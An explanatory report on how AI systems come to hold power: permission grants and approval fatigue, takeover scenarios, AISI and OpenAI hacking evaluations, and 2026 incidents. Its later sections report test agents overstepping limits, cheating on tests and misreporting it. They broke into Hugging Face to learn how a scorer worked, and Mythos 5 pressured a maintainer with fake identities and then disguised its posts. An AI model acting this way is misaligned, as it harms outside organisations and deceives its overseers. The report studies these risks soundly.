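The simplest reason to give an AI system more access is that it saves work. If a programming agent can read code but not run it, the user has to run the program, copy out the error message and ask again. An agent with permission to run code can test the program, read the error and try another fix without the user. Anthropic found that, among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The models and the product also improved over those months, so the extra independence may not have caused the higher success rate. But people who find that an agent rarely needs help have an obvious reason to supervise it less closely.

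Approving every action is also tiresome. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of its requests for permission. That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly every request if most were safe. Anthropic therefore had a research firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a programming session, the firm replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

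The testers were working on somebody else's code in a test environment, so they had less to lose than they would at work. Anthropic also had an interest in promoting its automatic check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Even so, the decline over a session is hard to explain unless people were paying less attention. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, agrees that confirmation fatigue is real but notes that the automatic check would still let 11 percent of the commands through. The software company Gusto adopted the check because fatigue was leading its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely.

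Long tasks make human oversight harder. In Anthropic's sample of customers' tool calls, humans were involved in some way in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67 percent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. A job of 400 steps is much harder to check than a job of three, and it is also the kind of job people most want an agent to do.

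Competition gives firms another reason to loosen their checks. Anthropic says that, among its business customers, users of automatic checking complete about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed code changes). The most enthusiastic programmers may have adopted it first, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit. A manager at a rival firm may still feel unable to ignore the figure. In Noahpinion, Smith doubts that biology laboratories all over the world will insist on keeping humans involved if full automation makes them more productive.

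So far, though, it is hard to show that firms which withhold access fall behind. The share of McKinsey's respondents who credit AI with any of their organisation's operating profit stayed at 37 percent, even as large firms scaled up more agents. About a fifth told Tinkoff and colleagues that operating costs were limiting their use of AI. If competition is pushing managers to grant access, many must be responding to profits they expect rather than profits they have seen, since fear of missing out can make people act as quickly as losing money does.

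Each grant also looks small to the person who makes it. Suppose an office manager lets an agent read incoming email so that it can sort complaints. A month later she lets it open the customer files to look up what people are complaining about, and then she lets it send replies. Each decision is reasonable, but together they give the agent everything it needs to comply if a stranger emails it an instruction to send out the customer files. In this kind of attack, which researchers call prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Stein notes that an agent can act on malicious instructions only if it has tools to act with. The manager granted those tools one at a time, without deciding whether strangers should be able to use them.

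The supply of new tools is also growing, partly because agents now help write them. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62 percent of the MCP servers published in February 2026, compared with 6 percent in January 2025. People still choose which tools to install, but they no longer have to wait for a person to write them.

Taking a power back can be harder than granting it, because people lose the skills to do the work themselves. On his blog Noahpinion, Noah Smith describes a randomised trial by Anthropic in which programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those with AI assistance scored 17 percent lower on a quiz about code they had written minutes before. Smith worries about a society that can't repair its own tractors, which would be a far greater loss of skill than the trial found. But a firm whose staff have forgotten how a system works will be reluctant to disconnect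 the agent that runs it.

### How it could go wrong without a break-in

AI agents already do damage with access that people gave them. Stein cites cases in which they deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. Several writers have described how AIs could harm a whole society in the same way, starting with only the access people gave them.

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a future in which companies let machine learning systems run factories, warehouses, shipping and construction. Other systems write software, invest money and design more factories. Developers train all of them to produce results that people rate highly. The economy becomes too complicated for anyone to follow, so people judge it by reports, measurements and camera images. When they discover that a system has cheated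 to produce good figures, they add sensors and audits and train it again. Obvious cheating becomes rare, but the training also rewards any cheating that the audits miss. Eventually the systems take control of the sensors, and people still see a prosperous world on their screens after they have lost control of it.

In the last step, the AI systems seize equipment they already run. Systems working for competing companies would have every reason to report each other, but in Christiano's story this doesn't expose the plot, because the plans are too intricate for people to see the harm even when another system points out the possible problems. This is a strong assumption, and much of the story depends on it. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he adds that somebody who deploys an AI system today often has to understand the job quite well, but that deployment can also be automated.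 After that, people might not understand what they were handing over.

Christiano writes that alignment is harder, society more competent and the outcome worse in the story than he expects, perhaps at the 10th to 20th percentile in each respect, so it is not his forecast. The story is useful as a test of the idea that sensible people would notice and stop, because the people in it are unusually sensible and respond to every problem they can see.

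Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, puts more weight on competition in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In one of his stories, companies buy software that recommends business decisions, and managers find that it can do almost all of their job. The more automated companies negotiate and deliver faster, so they increasingly trade with each other. Together they come to cover materials, construction, energy and manufacturing, forming a "production web" that needs nothing from outside companies. The web keeps producing more and eventually uses up or destroys things that people need and machines do not, such as drinkable water and breathable air.

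Critch's title refers to processes whose outcome depends little on who carries out each part. If one company in the web slows down out of caution, its customers switch to others and production continues. Improving one company's AI therefore doesn't solve the problem. But the story doesn't explain why companies would destroy the air their own shareholders breathe. A company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could be just as automated and efficient. Either the systems must pursue production against their owners' wishes, or the damage must work like pollution, where each owner gains from their own factory and suffers from everyone else's. Governments have often regulated pollution, and they could regulate this damage too if they still understood what the companies were doing and could still enforce a rule against them.

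In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues question whether governments would want to limit the powers people give AI. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of this work, people lose bargaining power, even if no AI ever seeks power and no law is repealed. The loss can also spread from one area to another. For instance, companies that earn their money from AI can use that money to influence the government that regulates them.

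The argument gets some support from countries where the government lives on oil revenue. These governments depend less on their taxpayers, and many of them listen less to their citizens. But Norway has remained a healthy democracy with a lot of oil, probably because its democratic institutions were strong before oil was found. States look after people partly because they depend on them. They also have other reasons, but nobody knows how long those would last if the dependence ended.

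Stix and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep rising, along with the economic and military benefits of giving AI systems broad access. They think even organisations that begin carefully will then lose too much by restricting their systems to keep doing so. Given these incentives, they consider it implausible that society will avoid a "state of vulnerability", in which a malfunction could be enough to cause a loss of control. They argue that a loss of control would then probably follow sooner or later, because nobody can guarantee that a complicated system will never malfunction.

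Measurements support the forecast that access will grow, at least for software work. The second forecast depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance of a loss of control stays at p each year, the chance of avoiding one for n years is (1 − p)^n. At 1 percent a year, this is about 37 percent after a century and approaches zero as n grows. If the yearly chance starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the chance of a loss of control ever happening stays below 2 percent. Stix and colleagues would therefore need to show both that malfunctions can't be ruled out and that safeguards will not improve fast enough to keep pushing the risk down. They give no probability for any particular scenario, and they recommend layers of safeguards to prevent a loss of control even in a vulnerable society.

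### What people still withhold

People are giving AI systems power faster in some areas than in others. IDM reports that 12 percent of respondents to a McKinsey survey said they were scaling agents in IT, but only 3 percent in manufacturing. In a survey of practitioners cited by Stein, 68 percent restricted their agents, typically to ten steps or fewer before a human stepped in. Narayanan and Kapoor expect power to pass to AI slowly. They argue that errors are hard to catch in safety-critical work, which delays adoption. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. The example supports their argument for caution, but hospitals were already using the tool when researchers found the fault.

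The law also gives firms a reason to limit the powers they give AI systems. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about fares for bereaved relatives. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Companies also object to other people's agents. Staufer and colleagues report that Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent on Amazon's site.

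Liability works best when a victim can trace the harm to one company. Several companies often contribute to a business agent, and Staufer and colleagues found that the platforms for building such agents often leave safeguards to the customer. If the agent does harm, the companies can blame each other. Liability also applies only after the harm is done, so it does little to deter accidents that would cause far more damage than the company could pay for, or that would leave no working courts.

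The clearest example of a withheld power is the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Stix and colleagues, who otherwise recommend weighing risks against benefits, say that nobody should give an AI direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement shows that rivals can refuse an AI a particular power even while they compete in almost everything else. However, it has no means of enforcement, and it leaves both countries free to use AI in the warning systems and intelligence analysis that would inform the decision.

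## How well can AI systems hack, and why does this skill matter so much here?

When people withhold a power from an AI system, they usually rely on software to enforce the decision. For example, if a firm bars its AI assistant from making payments, a program in the accounts system has to reject any payment the assistant orders. If that program has a flaw, the assistant may be able to make payments anyway. An AI good at hacking could use such flaws to gain many kinds of power, including ones that people have deliberately kept from it.

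### Why a flaw works like a permission

Most skills don't change what a system can access, but hacking can. A model that is good at hacking might be able to open a laboratory door with a networked electronic lock, whereas getting better at chemistry wouldn't help it do so. The programmer of the lock's software may have overlooked some unusual input that opens it for a stranger. Such a flaw has the same effect as a permission, except that nobody granted it and no settings page lists it. Developers repair the flaws they know about, but large programs usually contain others they haven't found. Security researchers call these zero-days, because the developers have had zero days to fix them.

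Break-ins also build on each other. A computer that an intruder controls may hold passwords for other computers, bank details that can pay for rented servers, or enough processing power to run more copies of the AI. Suppose that each break-in opens k further systems on average. The expected total, counting the first system, is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

as long as k is below 1. At k = 0.5 the intruder ends up with two systems on average, and at k = 0.9 with ten. At 1 or above the sum has no limit, and access can keep growing until the intruder runs out of systems or somebody stops it. Real networks are less regular than this, since a company may keep its payroll well apart from its website. But the sum shows how a moderate gain in skill can bring a very large gain in access.

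Developers would also find it hard to leave hacking out of a model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) believes the ability increasingly comes as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. Fixing a bug and exploiting it both require finding it first, so a company that trains a good programming agent will probably get a fairly good hacker as well.

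An AI still needs a channel to start hacking from, and hacking can't turn a valve that only opens by hand. How much access an AI could gain therefore depends on how well it hacks, how well people have secured the systems around it, and what those systems control.

### From single tasks to whole networks

AISI has tested how well AI models can hack since 2023. In its shorter tasks, a model must break into one small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The hardest of these tasks typically require a human with ten or more years of experience. No model could complete one before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, succeeded at 73 percent of them.

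A real attack consists of many such steps in the right order, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for testing whole attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

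In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. It also became the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a range involving industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. Two equally good models could easily differ by three successes in ten attempts, so the step from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement on its own. The change from no model finishing to several successes within weeks is harder to explain by chance.

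AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures progress by how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. The revision raises the growth over a year from about 2.8 times to about 5.9 times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

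The faster estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out. A separate study by the research firm Lyptus Research, which worked with ten professional security experts, also found that progress is speeding up. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the study found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months since 2019.

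But AISI's tasks are now too short to show how long a job the newest models can handle. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest of them 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. It did so even though AISI had limited how much text each model could process, to keep the results comparable over the years. The time a human needs is also only a rough guide to how hard a task is for an AI, which may be quick at some things that take people a long time and fail at others they find easy.

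"The Last Ones" was also an easy target, with no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model started with a foothold inside the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but said it could not tell how the model would do against a well-defended one.

### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

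OpenAI sorts its models by how dangerous their abilities could be, and its rules for cyber security put the line at hardened targets, meaning systems whose owners have worked to remove weaknesses. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model reaches the "Critical" level if it meets either of two conditions:

1. It can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks, without human intervention.
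2. It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than "High". On 7 August 2026 it said that it could not rule out the Critical level for a coming model called Astra, and on 1 September it made GPT-6 Astra the first model to receive that rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on a test of developing attacks from known flaws, but those flaws were public and might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore collected 20 serious flaws that had come to light more recently in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. Astra exploited these far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days in the process. In assessments led by human experts, it also broke through the protections of a hardened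 browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model rated High needs sufficient safeguards before release, while one rated Critical needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI says the safeguards must cover both criminals using the model and the model taking unauthorised actions when no user has asked for anything harmful. So OpenAI no longer assumes that a model is safe just because no customer has connected it to anything.

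Outsiders have been more cautious about Astra's skill. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, found that Astra could consistently discover and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. Astra scored 52 percent on evasion, roughly the skill of avoiding detection, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51 percent. Irregular and OpenAI may both be right, because they may have used different targets and "hardened" has no fixed standard. But anyone who reads "hardened" strictly could doubt that Astra had crossed the line in September.

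### A network with no planted way in

Three months later, AISI published a test that came closer to the second of OpenAI's conditions. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. In the earlier ranges, AISI had planted a route for the attacker to find, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no planted route. AISI gave the models no passwords or hints, only the instruction to gain administrator control over the research computers.

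GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault cut short its other run (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, 2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

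The models also got in using methods AISI had not seen from any model in its earlier ranges. They formed ideas about how the network worked, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

The result still falls well short of a break-in at a real company. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test shows what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do. The released versions refuse many requests of this kind. OpenAI reports that in its own test, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals make misuse less likely, but they don't reduce the model's hacking ability, which determines what it could gain access to if the refusals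 fail.

Protective software ran on the machines, but no person or AI watched for intruders and responded. An alert security team might well notice something in 15 hours. Help Net Security adds that one built-in Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and that the network was small, had no real users and used none of the cloud services on which most organisations rely. The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warned that the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. Irregular's flat score for evasion partly supports the second warning.

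A setup error by AISI also made the task easier by letting the models reach the company's internal systems from the beginning, when they should have had to break in from outside. An outside attacker would still face that difficult step, but an AI agent that a company has installed on its own network usually starts inside. The error arguably made the test more relevant to how far an AI could get beyond the access it was granted. An installed agent would usually also have some login details, which these models lacked.

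Other features of the test made it harder than real life. The models worked without human help or an internet connection. (AISI had tightened its control of internet access that autumn after agents in an earlier test acted against real people, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains.) Real networks also contain forgotten machines and careless users, which tend to help an intruder. The simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

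AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This reasonably describes the models' skill, since more time, better tools or a human assistant would probably improve their performance. But it doesn't apply to their chances against a guarded network, which a good security team could bring below what Zero Energy suggests. AISI plans tests that start both inside and outside the network, and it has said since the spring that it wants to add active defenders.

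### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

Better hacking gives an AI more access only if security doesn't improve as fast. Narayanan and Kapoor expect defenders to keep up, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued this in more detail in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He was answering the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, which has one ending where a superhuman AI kills humanity. Buterin objected that the scenario's leading AI becomes enormously more capable while everyone else's defences hardly improve.

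Buterin accepts that an attacker with sole access to a superintelligent tool for finding software flaws would find plenty. But if such tools are widely available, developers can run them on their own programs before release, leaving little for attackers to find. He expects some flaws to survive, for example where the developers' intentions are too complicated to state exactly, or in software where security doesn't matter much. He doesn't think these exceptions cover the systems that keep people alive. He admits that he is more optimistic than many security experts.

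Defenders do have advantages. They have the program's source code, can start before the attacker does, and can search for months without anyone trying to stop them. Repairing a flaw also removes it for every attacker at once. Anthropic tried to use this head start in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, in which companies used Mythos Preview to find software flaws so that people could repair them. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes the project as an alliance that includes rival AI developers. OpenAI said it was reporting the two zero-days that Astra found to the people who maintain the software. It also limited the model's most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers at first, with wider access for defenders to follow.

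Once a flaw is found, someone still has to write a correction, called a patch, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. Meanwhile, attackers can study the patch to learn where the flaw was. The NCSC now advises organisations to patch within hours, not days, but many test updates first because a faulty one can stop a whole business. When AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy in November, the simulated computers had no updates from September or later, and many real computers are further behind.

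Some equipment can't be patched at all. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* describes the NCSC's concern that critical sectors such as energy still run old systems that were never meant to be connected to the internet. These systems may be hard to update or unable to support modern protections. The NCSC recommends taking internet-facing systems offline if their owners can't scan, patch or monitor them. The advice is sound but hard to follow if engineers need the connection to control a pumping station.

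Many break-ins don't depend on hidden flaws. ITPro reports that 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began with attacks on public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or attacks on remote services. Phishing and stolen accounts can work even if the software has no flaws, so Buterin's tool would do little about an employee who gives away a password. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. These also exploited familiar weaknesses, but IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that they were faster, more persistent and cheaper than earlier attacks.

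This supports part of Buterin's case, because people already know how to fix most of the weaknesses that attackers use. Haigh says that none of his advice is new and that the necessary tools and standards exist. But people have known for decades that default passwords are unsafe, and organisations still use them. Buterin may be right about how secure software could eventually become, but the world may remain badly exposed for years before then, and a cheap, tireless attacker makes the most difference during those years.

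### How long the head start lasts

Schemes like Glasswing work only while the developer controls who can use the model. Once a comparable open-weight model appears, nobody can monitor its users or withdraw it. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured the gap between open-weight models and the frontier. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the cyber ranges it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

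The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a similar delay for general ability. It judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

Open-weight developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but users can often remove the refusals. AISI encountered hardly any refusals. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, occasionally declined a task, and AISI got round this by asking again. These models are also cheap to run. A full-length attempt at a range cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model did not get as far in the attack, but at that price an attacker with many possible targets could afford many failures.

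If the gap of four to seven months held for GPT-6 Astra, an open-weight model would match its hacking ability between January and April 2027. Haigh uses a slightly shorter lag of four to six months and expects such models during 2027. AISI warns that the earlier pace may not carry over to the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, because no open-weight model had matched them when it measured the lag. A year's lag would be long enough for an organisation to install updates and change its passwords, but short for replacing equipment.

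The lag gives defenders time against human attackers who have to wait for a public model, but not against the AI itself. A company's newest model has its skills during development, before anyone outside has used it to check their own software, so it could briefly be like the attacker in Buterin's argument who has the only good tool. The company could first have the model search the company's network for flaws and then fix them, but it would be relying on the model to report everything it found.

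## What happened when AI agents entered systems they had no permission to enter?

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack, usually with the filters that block hacking requests switched off. The model works in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from other systems. In 2026, agents in several tests of hacking ability reached the live internet and broke into real organisations' systems, or tried to, although nobody had asked them to attack anyone outside the test.

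### Hugging Face and Medicare

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible.

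The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break a program by using one particular flaw. Many of the 898 tasks may be impossible; OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave each other messages on an internal server, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

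OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that there were roughly 1,200 agents on the improvised message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Nearly all of them ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

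Agents got onto the internet on 8 July. Two days later, one found Hugging Face users' login details left exposed online, and on the afternoon of 11 July another ran its own commands on one of the company's live machines. Within 13 hours, agents had administrator-level access in more than one of Hugging Face's computer clusters. In all, they ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, copied some private data and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging. One agent altered a private code repository, but the change never reached the live product. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

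In the early hours of 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process killed them unexpectedly. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI still did not know it was involved when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a worried customer, to ask whether the attacker had touched OpenAI's data. On 20 July, while following up an unrelated alert, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face passwords among the files their agents had stored.

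The agents wanted better test scores. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to calculate the answer to any task, but they believed that OpenAI's automated scorer would read their records and disqualify any that cheated. According to Wijk and colleagues' reconstruction, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. The scorer did not in fact read the records, so an agent could have got full marks by submitting the calculated answer. The agents' written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was out of scope and unethical. They joined because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating, and because they tended to help their peers.

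The three investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises and agreed their questions with the company in advance. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but they report that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they note in the text. They had too many records to read themselves, so GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, did most of the reading. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. Their counts of agents and messages are probably sound because they checked them in several ways, but their account of why the agents acted is a little less reliable.

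OpenAI's agents also entered a government system. In late September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that one had broken into his country's Medicare statistics portal and opened both public and non-public files. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) briefly mentions the break-in among other cases of agents exceeding their limits during tests. It doesn't explain how the agent came to be online or what the non-public files contained, so we can't learn much from this case about how the limits failed.

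### Tests that were online by mistake

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. It found six runs in which its Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, explains that all six took place in test environments run by Irregular. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online without either company knowing, because the two had misunderstood each other.

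The most serious harm occurred because Irregular had given its fictional target a name that happened to belong to a real company. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 found the real company's site and attacked it, obtaining passwords and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site where programmers download code. The site's security system removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the third case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application.

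The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the company existed but continued anyway. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then dismissed this concern. One of its reasons was that the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the scene was staged. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped after concluding that it had broken into a real company.

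Anthropic finds it somewhat reassuring that the newest model behaved best, but notes that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. Anthropic has an interest in that description, but there is stronger evidence for it: the models used only simple methods, such as trying weak passwords, and kept working on the task they had been set.

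None of the three organisations raised the alarm, and the two that Anthropic was able to reach had not noticed anything. So the first break-in went undetected for about three months, and it might never have been discovered if OpenAI's agents had not caused a scandal elsewhere. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which is rare, but a company that runs this many tests will see rare events.

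OpenAI's models had the same trouble in Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of them, after being told in its instructions that it was offline, broke into a real website whose address happened to match a fictional target. The model also found and used credentials for the site. Irregular found no effect beyond the site's own data, although its audit was not finished. Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents with other laboratories' models in the same environment. OpenAI does not name these laboratories or describe any targets or damage, so these cases mainly suggest that the fault was in the shared environment.

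### A test with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access so they could download tools, and because it wanted to see what they could do with the means a human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

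In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone may use and propose changes to. It looked up the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent also sent files directly to real people. One recipient grew suspicious and opened the code only in an isolated environment built for that purpose.

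Another agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using the accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol picked up an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public. The runs were supposed to be separate, but one agent's break with the rules made the next one easier, so the 10 runs that went out of bounds are not independent events. The figures imply that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs went out of bounds, or about 21 percent. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it was one run in 35, or 3 percent. These rates are based on few runs, and many of the actions came from one persistent agent.

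The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff saw unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped everything within about an hour. They found no resulting real-world harm. They stress that no agent broke out of its sandbox, but admit that in several cases the attempt came close to succeeding and failed because someone was alert.

AISI is unsure whether the model knew it was dealing with real people, according to the institute's technical paper, which Willison quotes. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think that the task had no permitted solution. This may partly explain its behaviour, since ExploitGym's impossible tasks seem to have had a similar effect. But it doesn't fully explain it, because some agents went beyond what was permitted even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

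### How often agents attack without being asked

These incidents were discovered by chance or through later searches, so they don't show how often agents exceed their permissions. AISI had measured a milder kind of misconduct, cheating on hacking tests, which it defines as taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model in the study sometimes cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 percent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. When questioned afterwards, models often didn't admit it.

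AISI then built a simulation based on the summer's incidents, in which an agent could attack outsiders without affecting anyone real. AISI published the results on 28 September. The researchers checked whether agents would, without being asked, carry out a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people will install. With its hacking filters off, GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent, and the older GPT-5.5 never did.

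Astra often asked for permission first, which neither of the other models ever did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had reasoned that a human probably hadn't written the reply. The researchers also rewrote the instructions to state that only certain listed, local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on the simulated internet, as Help Net Security reports. AISI's main reservation is that the model may have noticed the simulation and behaved differently because of it. This can matter, as Mythos 5 went ahead with an attack on real systems after deciding they were fake.

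In OpenAI's own tests, however, GPT-6 Astra stayed within its limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company as saying that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI's safety overview of Astra adds that in realistic browsing and office work, the model is much less likely than its predecessor to take excessive access or get round controls. Astra may respect clearly stated limits better than Sol but go further when limits are vague, though AISI's rewritten instructions were clear enough and still did not stop it every time. Because the tests rank the two models in opposite orders, they are weak evidence that newer models are becoming either safer or more dangerous.

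### Granted, left open or taken

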